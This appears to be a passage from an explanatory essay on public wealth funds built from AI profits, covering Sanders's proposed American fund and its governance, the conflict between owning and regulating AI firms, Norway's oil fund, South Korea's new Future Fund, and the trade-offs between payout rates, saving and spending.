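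A state commission reviewed the rules and in October 2026 proposed allowing investment in some companies tied to nuclear weapons. Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg had called it a paradox that a NATO member's fund could not own the companies behind NATO's deterrent. Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reports that a member of parliament for the Greens, on whose votes the government depends, called the proposal "completely crazy". NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that the commission also wanted to give the central bank more responsibility for following up on companies. American politicians would probably argue far more about a fund with 50 per cent stakes than Norwegian politicians do about one with stakes of 1 or 2 per cent.

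### A shareholder that steers

Sanders wants the public to use its power as an owner. Under his bill, a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a list that Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would have a chair, a vice chair, and one member each for labor, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. In his op-ed, Sanders also asked for as many seats on each company's board as the other shareholders have.

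The case for giving the fund votes and board seats is that regulators usually see a product late and from outside, while a director can learn of a dangerous project before it is finished and vote to stop it. Private shareholders suffer little if a model puts people out of work or helps a criminal build a weapon, so they have less reason to object. If the public owned half a company without votes, the founders would still decide what to do with the public's half. In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*).

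But the commission would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These will often conflict, and the bill's summary doesn't rank them. Delaying a risky model, for example, might protect the public but make the company lose its lead. Fair competition is an especially difficult goal because the commission would own half of every large AI company. Like any owner of all the competitors, it would earn more if they competed less. If one company cut its prices to win customers from another, the fund's losses on the second would offset much of its gains on the first.

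The Hoover Institution cites the early history of Social Security, the American public pension system, as a warning. The 1935 law provided for a large reserve built up from payroll taxes, and policymakers debated whether to invest it in company shares and bonds. Business groups objected, as did Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator who supported Social Security but feared that this would give the federal government too much power over business. Many New Deal supporters had similar worries. Congress therefore restricted the reserve to special Treasury securities, and within four years it had largely given up on a big reserve and was paying pensions out of current taxes.

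This episode shows how quickly a legislature can abandon a savings plan. It is weaker evidence that public ownership corrupts business, since the government never bought the shares. Another drawback of the compromise was that the pension system held only Treasury securities, so it lent its savings to the government and acquired no claim on the profits of private companies.

The Hoover Institution's example of good management is CPP Investments. The Canadian parliament created it in 1997 to invest pension contributions, and it now manages more than C$700 billion. An independent process selects its directors for their expertise. The board, rather than elected officials, appoints the managers and sets investment policy. The law keeps the assets separate from the government's finances, and changing that law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. In the United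 States, a later Congress could rewrite the Sanders commission's mandate with an ordinary law.

Canada can leave decisions to experts because their task is mainly financial and anyone can compare their returns with the market's. How many jobs to sacrifice for a safer model is a political judgment that experts cannot settle, so a commission that makes it should answer to voters. Sanders therefore could not copy the Canadian board without giving up most of the control he wants.

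### When the regulator owns the company

In their Guardian column *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier share Senator Sanders' aims but think ownership would work against them. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake would double in value, so its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. The government would have reason to weaken regulation, hold back competitors and encourage people to use AI even where it does harm.

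Ethan Zuckerman similarly suggests in Prospect that Sam Altman may regard giving away 5 per cent of OpenAI as cheap insurance against regulation, or as a way to get Chinese competitors banned. This is plausible because shareholders who give up 5 per cent break even if friendlier treatment raises the company's value by a little over 5 per cent.

The larger a government's stake in AI companies, the greater the conflict between owning them and regulating them. A safety rule that reduced the value of AI companies by 10 per cent would cost Sanders's fund $700 billion on paper, while a government with 5 per cent of OpenAI would lose about $4 billion. The smaller stake gives the government less reason to avoid the rule, but also gives it almost no votes. The United States already has some of this conflict, since its government owns 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel, as Cappelletti and Kim noted.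 Norway avoids most of this conflict by investing abroad. It owns part of Nvidia, but the United States decides which chips Nvidia may export.

Both articles cite Norway's oil policy as evidence. Sanders and Schneier argue that the Norwegian fund's stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener, and that the government's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. However, most of that dependence comes from the state's taxes on, and ownership in, the domestic oil industry, and much less comes from the fund's small holdings abroad. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, so it loses 78 kroner in revenue when a rule reduces a company's profit by 100 kroner.

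This weakens the case for Sanders and Schneier's alternative, which is to tax AI companies instead of owning them. They mention a tax on the energy that data centres use, but a government that relied on that revenue would want more data centres. Still, a tax does not put officials on company boards, where they would have to consider the company's interests as well as the public's. To influence how companies behave, Sanders and Schneier propose that governments run their own AI models, as Swiss public institutions do with Apertus. They concede that Apertus does not seriously compete with the best commercial models, so for now it puts little pressure on AI companies.

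A government could reduce the conflict by giving AI regulation to an agency with its own budget and fixed terms for its leaders, and by barring the fund's managers from lobbying that agency. It could also take non-voting shares, which would keep the commission out of business decisions but abandon Sanders's aim of steering the companies. None of these measures would change the incentives of the finance ministry, which would count on the fund's yearly payments in its budget.

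## How much to save, how much to spend, and who receives it

Norway can pay all its oil revenue into its fund because it knows which revenue comes from oil. Government revenue from AI arrives mixed with other tax revenue. When chip makers do well, they pay more corporation tax, their staff pay more income tax on bonuses, and investors pay more tax on share trades. *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?* (이, 2026) reports that all three taxes brought in more in South Korea in 2026, but so did value-added tax, because people spent more and imports grew. Nobody can say exactly how much of the increase came from AI, so South Korea has based its savings rule on an estimate.

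### A Facebook post and a falling market

On 11 May 2026, Kim Yong-beom, policy chief in South Korea's presidential office, posted an essay on Facebook about the profits that AI was bringing to the country's two big memory-chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. He argued that the whole nation had spent half a century building the industrial base behind these profits, so part of the gains should go back to all citizens. He called this principle a citizen dividend and cited Norway, which he said "did not treat a resource boom as a temporary windfall" (Financial News, *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend*, 2026).

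The next day South Korea's main share index fell by as much as 5.1 per cent. It recovered part of the loss after Kim explained that he wanted to use extra revenue from existing taxes rather than a new tax on profits, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026). His office called the post a personal opinion.

The post may not have caused the fall, which left the index about 2.3 per cent down at the close. Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom’s “AI National Dividend” the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?* points out that the market opened 1.7 per cent higher the morning after Kim published it and began to fall only at around 10 a.m. Investors also had other reasons to sell, including a long rally and upcoming American inflation figures.

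Park Su-young, an opposition lawmaker, replied that the chip industry is cyclical and that nobody knew when the boom would end. Kim had suggested that AI could turn South Korea from a cyclical exporter into something closer to a technology monopoly. The country should save most of the money for the next slump if Park is right, but it can safely spend more if Kim is. In April a lawmaker from the ruling party had already asked for a share for farmers and fishermen, because the trade agreements that helped exporters had hurt them.

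### Saving what exceeds the trend

The government announced a fund in July and published the rules in August. *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* (Jun, 2026) describes a benchmark based on the average annual growth of tax revenue over the past ten years. The government would pay projected revenue above the benchmark, which it calls windfall revenue, into the fund, and could withdraw money when revenue fell below the benchmark. It may also pay in some of its excess revenue, which is whatever it collects beyond its own forecast.

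To illustrate the benchmark with invented numbers, suppose tax revenue has grown by 5 per cent a year for ten years and now stands at 100. A boom lifts it to 150, where it stays. The table assumes that the benchmark grows each year from its own previous level.

| Year of the boom | Tax revenue | Average growth over the previous ten years | Benchmark | Paid into the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 5.0% | 105 | 45 |
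| 2 | 150 | 9.5% | 115 | 35 |
| 3 | 150 | 9.0% | 125 | 25 |
| 4 | 150 | 8.5% | 136 | 14 |
| 5 | 150 | 8.0% | 147 | 3 |
| 6 | 150 | 7.5% | 158 | −8 |

By the sixth year the government could withdraw money from the fund, even though revenue would still be 50 per cent higher than before the boom. The single year of 50 per cent growth stays in the average for a decade and raises the benchmark. If the average had stayed at 5 per cent, the benchmark would not have overtaken revenue until the ninth year.

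This is reasonable if the boom is permanent, because the budget should then treat the higher revenue as normal. But if revenue fell back to 100 in the seventh year, the government would be spending 158 a year. The fund would hold about 114 before investment returns, enough to cover the annual shortfall of 58 for about two years.

The deposit also depends on a forecast of tax revenue. In 2023 South Korea collected 56.4 trillion won less tax than it had budgeted, and in 2024 it collected 30.8 trillion won less, according to 김 (2026), in *200조 넘보는 미래기금…‘쌓는 법’은 있는데 ‘쓰는 곳’은*. If revenue fell short like this again, the government would have to reduce its deposit or borrow to make it.

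A savings rule also takes money from whoever would otherwise have received it. South Korean local governments are entitled to 19.24 per cent of most domestic tax revenue, but the government's bill excluded deposits in the fund from the calculation. As 김 explains, if the state collects 100 won and puts 30 into the fund, the local share falls from 19.24 won to 13.47.

### What the Future Fund will pay for

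On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget, which should give the Future Fund 201.5 trillion won (about $152 billion). According to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026), this is the 162.3 trillion won that the government proposed in September, nearly all of it windfall revenue, plus 39.2 trillion won of excess revenue.

About 39 trillion won will go to programmes for young people, growth industries, the regions and education, and 129.2 trillion will stay in reserve, according to 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*. Most of the rest will presumably go to reducing borrowing and to other government accounts. The reserve is about one and a half times the combined tax shortfall of 2023 and 2024, so it could cover a fairly bad slump.

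South Korea has borrowed Norway's idea of setting money aside but not its spending limit. A three per cent limit on 201.5 trillion won would allow about 6 trillion in spending, but the Future Fund's programmes alone will cost more than six times that in the first year. The Norwegian fund has no programmes of its own. 이 reports that ministries received at least as much as they had asked for in 125 of the 131 programmes in the draft.

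A parliamentary review found that 40 per cent of the programme money in the draft was for existing programmes that the government had moved into the fund unchanged (여 2026, *빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈…162조 미래기금의 숙제*). The part of the fund meant for growth industries included 350 billion won for discounts on electricity bills.

Parliament tightened the rules somewhat. The government now needs parliament's approval to change spending on a major item by more than 20 per cent, down from 30. It may also use spare money to redeem government bonds, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026), after the opposition had argued for repaying debt instead of creating the fund. But parliament also added 4.1 trillion won to the budget and charged it to the fund. Some of this pays for childcare and allowances, which will cost money every year.

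Parliament's budget office expects windfall revenue in 2027 and 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030. The International Monetary Fund welcomed the fund as a buffer but warned against paying for permanent commitments with volatile revenue. Parliament then used part of the 4.1 trillion to pay for such commitments.

In November, 52 economists objected to the reserve itself, 104.4 trillion won in the draft. The government would borrow about 100 trillion won in the same year, at 4.07 per cent on recent rates, while it expected to earn 3.85 per cent on its savings. The economists put the loss at more than 200 billion won a year. Ryu Deok-hyun, a presidential adviser, replied that they were counting the debt and ignoring the asset. He is right that the money does not disappear, and the loss is only about 0.2 per cent of the reserve. But a government that borrows less now can usually borrow more later,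 so the reserve is worth this cost only if borrowing in a slump would be much harder or more expensive.

In Ireland, three multinational groups paid 46 per cent of corporation tax in 2024. The country plans to save 0.8 per cent of its GDP each year from 2024 to 2035 in a fund that it cannot withdraw from before 2041. It has a separate fund for downturns, whereas South Korea keeps its emergency savings and investment money in one fund with no lock-up period.

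### What a payout rate does to the fund

Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would pay out 5 per cent of the fund's market value each year. On $7 trillion this is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each person in the United States. Norway's 3 per cent would give $210 billion, or about $600 a person. The bill's summary mentions both payments of more than $1,000 and spending on health care, education and housing. The fund could not afford both at the start, because the payments alone would use up the $350 billion.

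Without new deposits, the fund's future value depends on the difference between its real return and its payout rate:

*real value after t years = value today × (1 + real return − payout rate)^t*

If the real return is 3 per cent, as Norway assumes for its own fund, a 5 per cent payout shrinks the fund by 2 per cent a year and halves its real value in about 34 years. Payments shrink with the fund, and after about 25 years they would be smaller than the $600 that a 3 per cent payout would still provide.

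A 5 per cent payout could last if AI shares earned at least 5 per cent a year after inflation. This is possible because Sanders's fund would hold only shares, which usually earn more than Norway's mix of shares and bonds. But payments would rise and fall with share prices. The Norwegian fund's managers assume that shares would lose 53 per cent in an AI crash. If AI shares fell that much, the payment would drop from about $1,000 to less than $500. The summary of Sanders's bill describes no gradual adjustment like the one Norway's rule allows.

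The summary also says, misleadingly, that the companies rather than the federal government would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it could not end up poorer than it began. But the fund would own half of each company and so bear half the loss, which would also hurt anyone who had come to rely on its payments.

Smaller stakes produce very small payments. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. A 5 per cent stake would be worth $87.5 billion, and paying out 3 per cent of that each year would give each American about $8.

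### Selling everything within ten years

A fund can also deliberately pay out its capital. In the Fulcrum opinion piece *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?*, Steven Hill describes OpenAI's proposed gift of shares as the start of such a plan. If other AI companies matched the gift, the US government would receive shares worth about $800 billion, sell them over ten years and then close the fund. The ten-year sale is unconfirmed and fits poorly with reports that OpenAI's executives had Alaska's permanent fund in mind.

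Selling a tenth of the shares each year would raise $80 billion annually at constant prices, or about $235 a person. A permanent fund with a 3 per cent payout would provide $24 billion, or about $70 a person, but it would still be paying when today's children retired. Hill prefers a permanent fund and thinks the $800 billion could gain $1.4 trillion to $2.5 trillion, depending on how the government invests it and for how long. That is too optimistic for a ten-year plan, because even if the government sold nothing and earned 10 per cent a year, the gain would be less than $1.3 trillion.

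Spending the money within ten years could still make sense if AI displaces many workers during that time and later generations are much richer.

### Whether later generations need the money

Norway saves because its oil will run out. Selling AI does not use it up, and income from it may grow for decades. People in 2060 could then be much richer than people today, in which case a fund that saved for them would move money from a poorer generation to a richer one.

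Whether to save or spend depends partly on how much less an extra dollar helps a richer person. Suppose it helps half as much when someone is twice as rich. If incomes grow by 3 per cent a year, people will be about 2.4 times as rich in 30 years, and an extra dollar will help them less by the same factor. But a dollar invested at a 3 per cent real return will have grown to about $2.40, so saving it does exactly as much good as spending it today. Spending now is better if incomes grow faster than the investment, and saving is better if they grow more slowly. Growth driven by AI would probably raise the return on AI shares too, so fast income growth alone does not show that spending now is better.

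A country can also grow richer on average while many of its people lose their wages. A future government could tax the winners to help those who lost out, but if companies had moved their profits abroad, it would need shares to reach them. This is a reason to keep the shares and pay out slowly, even if AI income keeps growing.

The risk of a bust also favours saving, because spending too much during a temporary boom does more harm than saving too much during a lasting one. A government that overspends has to cut services or raise taxes in a slump, when people can least afford it. If it saves too much, it can still spend the money a few years later. South Korea, whose parliament's forecast includes only two years of windfall revenue, therefore has a stronger reason to save than a country that owned half of a growing industry.

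However, a government preparing for a bust needs a different kind of fund from Norway's. It needs enough savings for a few bad years, held in cash and safe bonds that it can sell quickly, but it does not need to preserve the capital forever. 김 notes that the South Korean bill also allowed the government to invest the reserve in shares, which it might have to sell at low prices in a slump.

### Cheques or public services

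Kim called his idea a dividend, but he suggested many uses for the money, including reducing the national debt, paying a basic income in rural areas, raising pensions and funding accounts for retraining. The Future Fund will mostly finance programmes. Parliament moved child allowances and grants for marriages and births, the items most like direct cash payments, out of the fund and into other parts of the budget.

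Equal cheques are simple, since officials do not have to work out who lost a job because of AI, which is often impossible to tell. They also help poorer people most in proportion to their income. A payment of $1,000 adds 5 per cent to an income of $20,000 and half a per cent to an income of $200,000. But equal cheques would be too small to replace a wage. If 10 million Americans lost their jobs to AI (an invented figure), $350 billion a year would give each of them $35,000, but only $1,000 if it were divided equally among the whole population. A government that mainly wants to protect people who lose their jobs should therefore spend the money on unemployment benefits and retraining, even though this will sometimes help people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

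Norwegians have begun to ask whether their fund should pay people directly. In *Fra velferdsstat til folkekapitalisme* (2026), Midttun, a professor emeritus at the BI business school, worries that AI will make societies richer while only a few people own the machines. He asks what would happen if the fund's returns, which have mainly financed the welfare state, went more directly to citizens. The NOK 579 billion that Norway planned to spend from the fund in 2026 would come to roughly NOK 100,000 per person.

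Norway's budget already depends on the money it draws from the fund. To send that money out as cheques, the state would have to raise taxes or cut services by the same amount. Poorer households would gain if it raised taxes on high incomes, but the sick and families with children could lose more than they received if it cut hospitals and schools. A government with a new AI fund would have more freedom, because nobody would depend on the fund's income yet. It would lose much of that freedom once it had hired nurses with the money or households had come to expect a yearly cheque.
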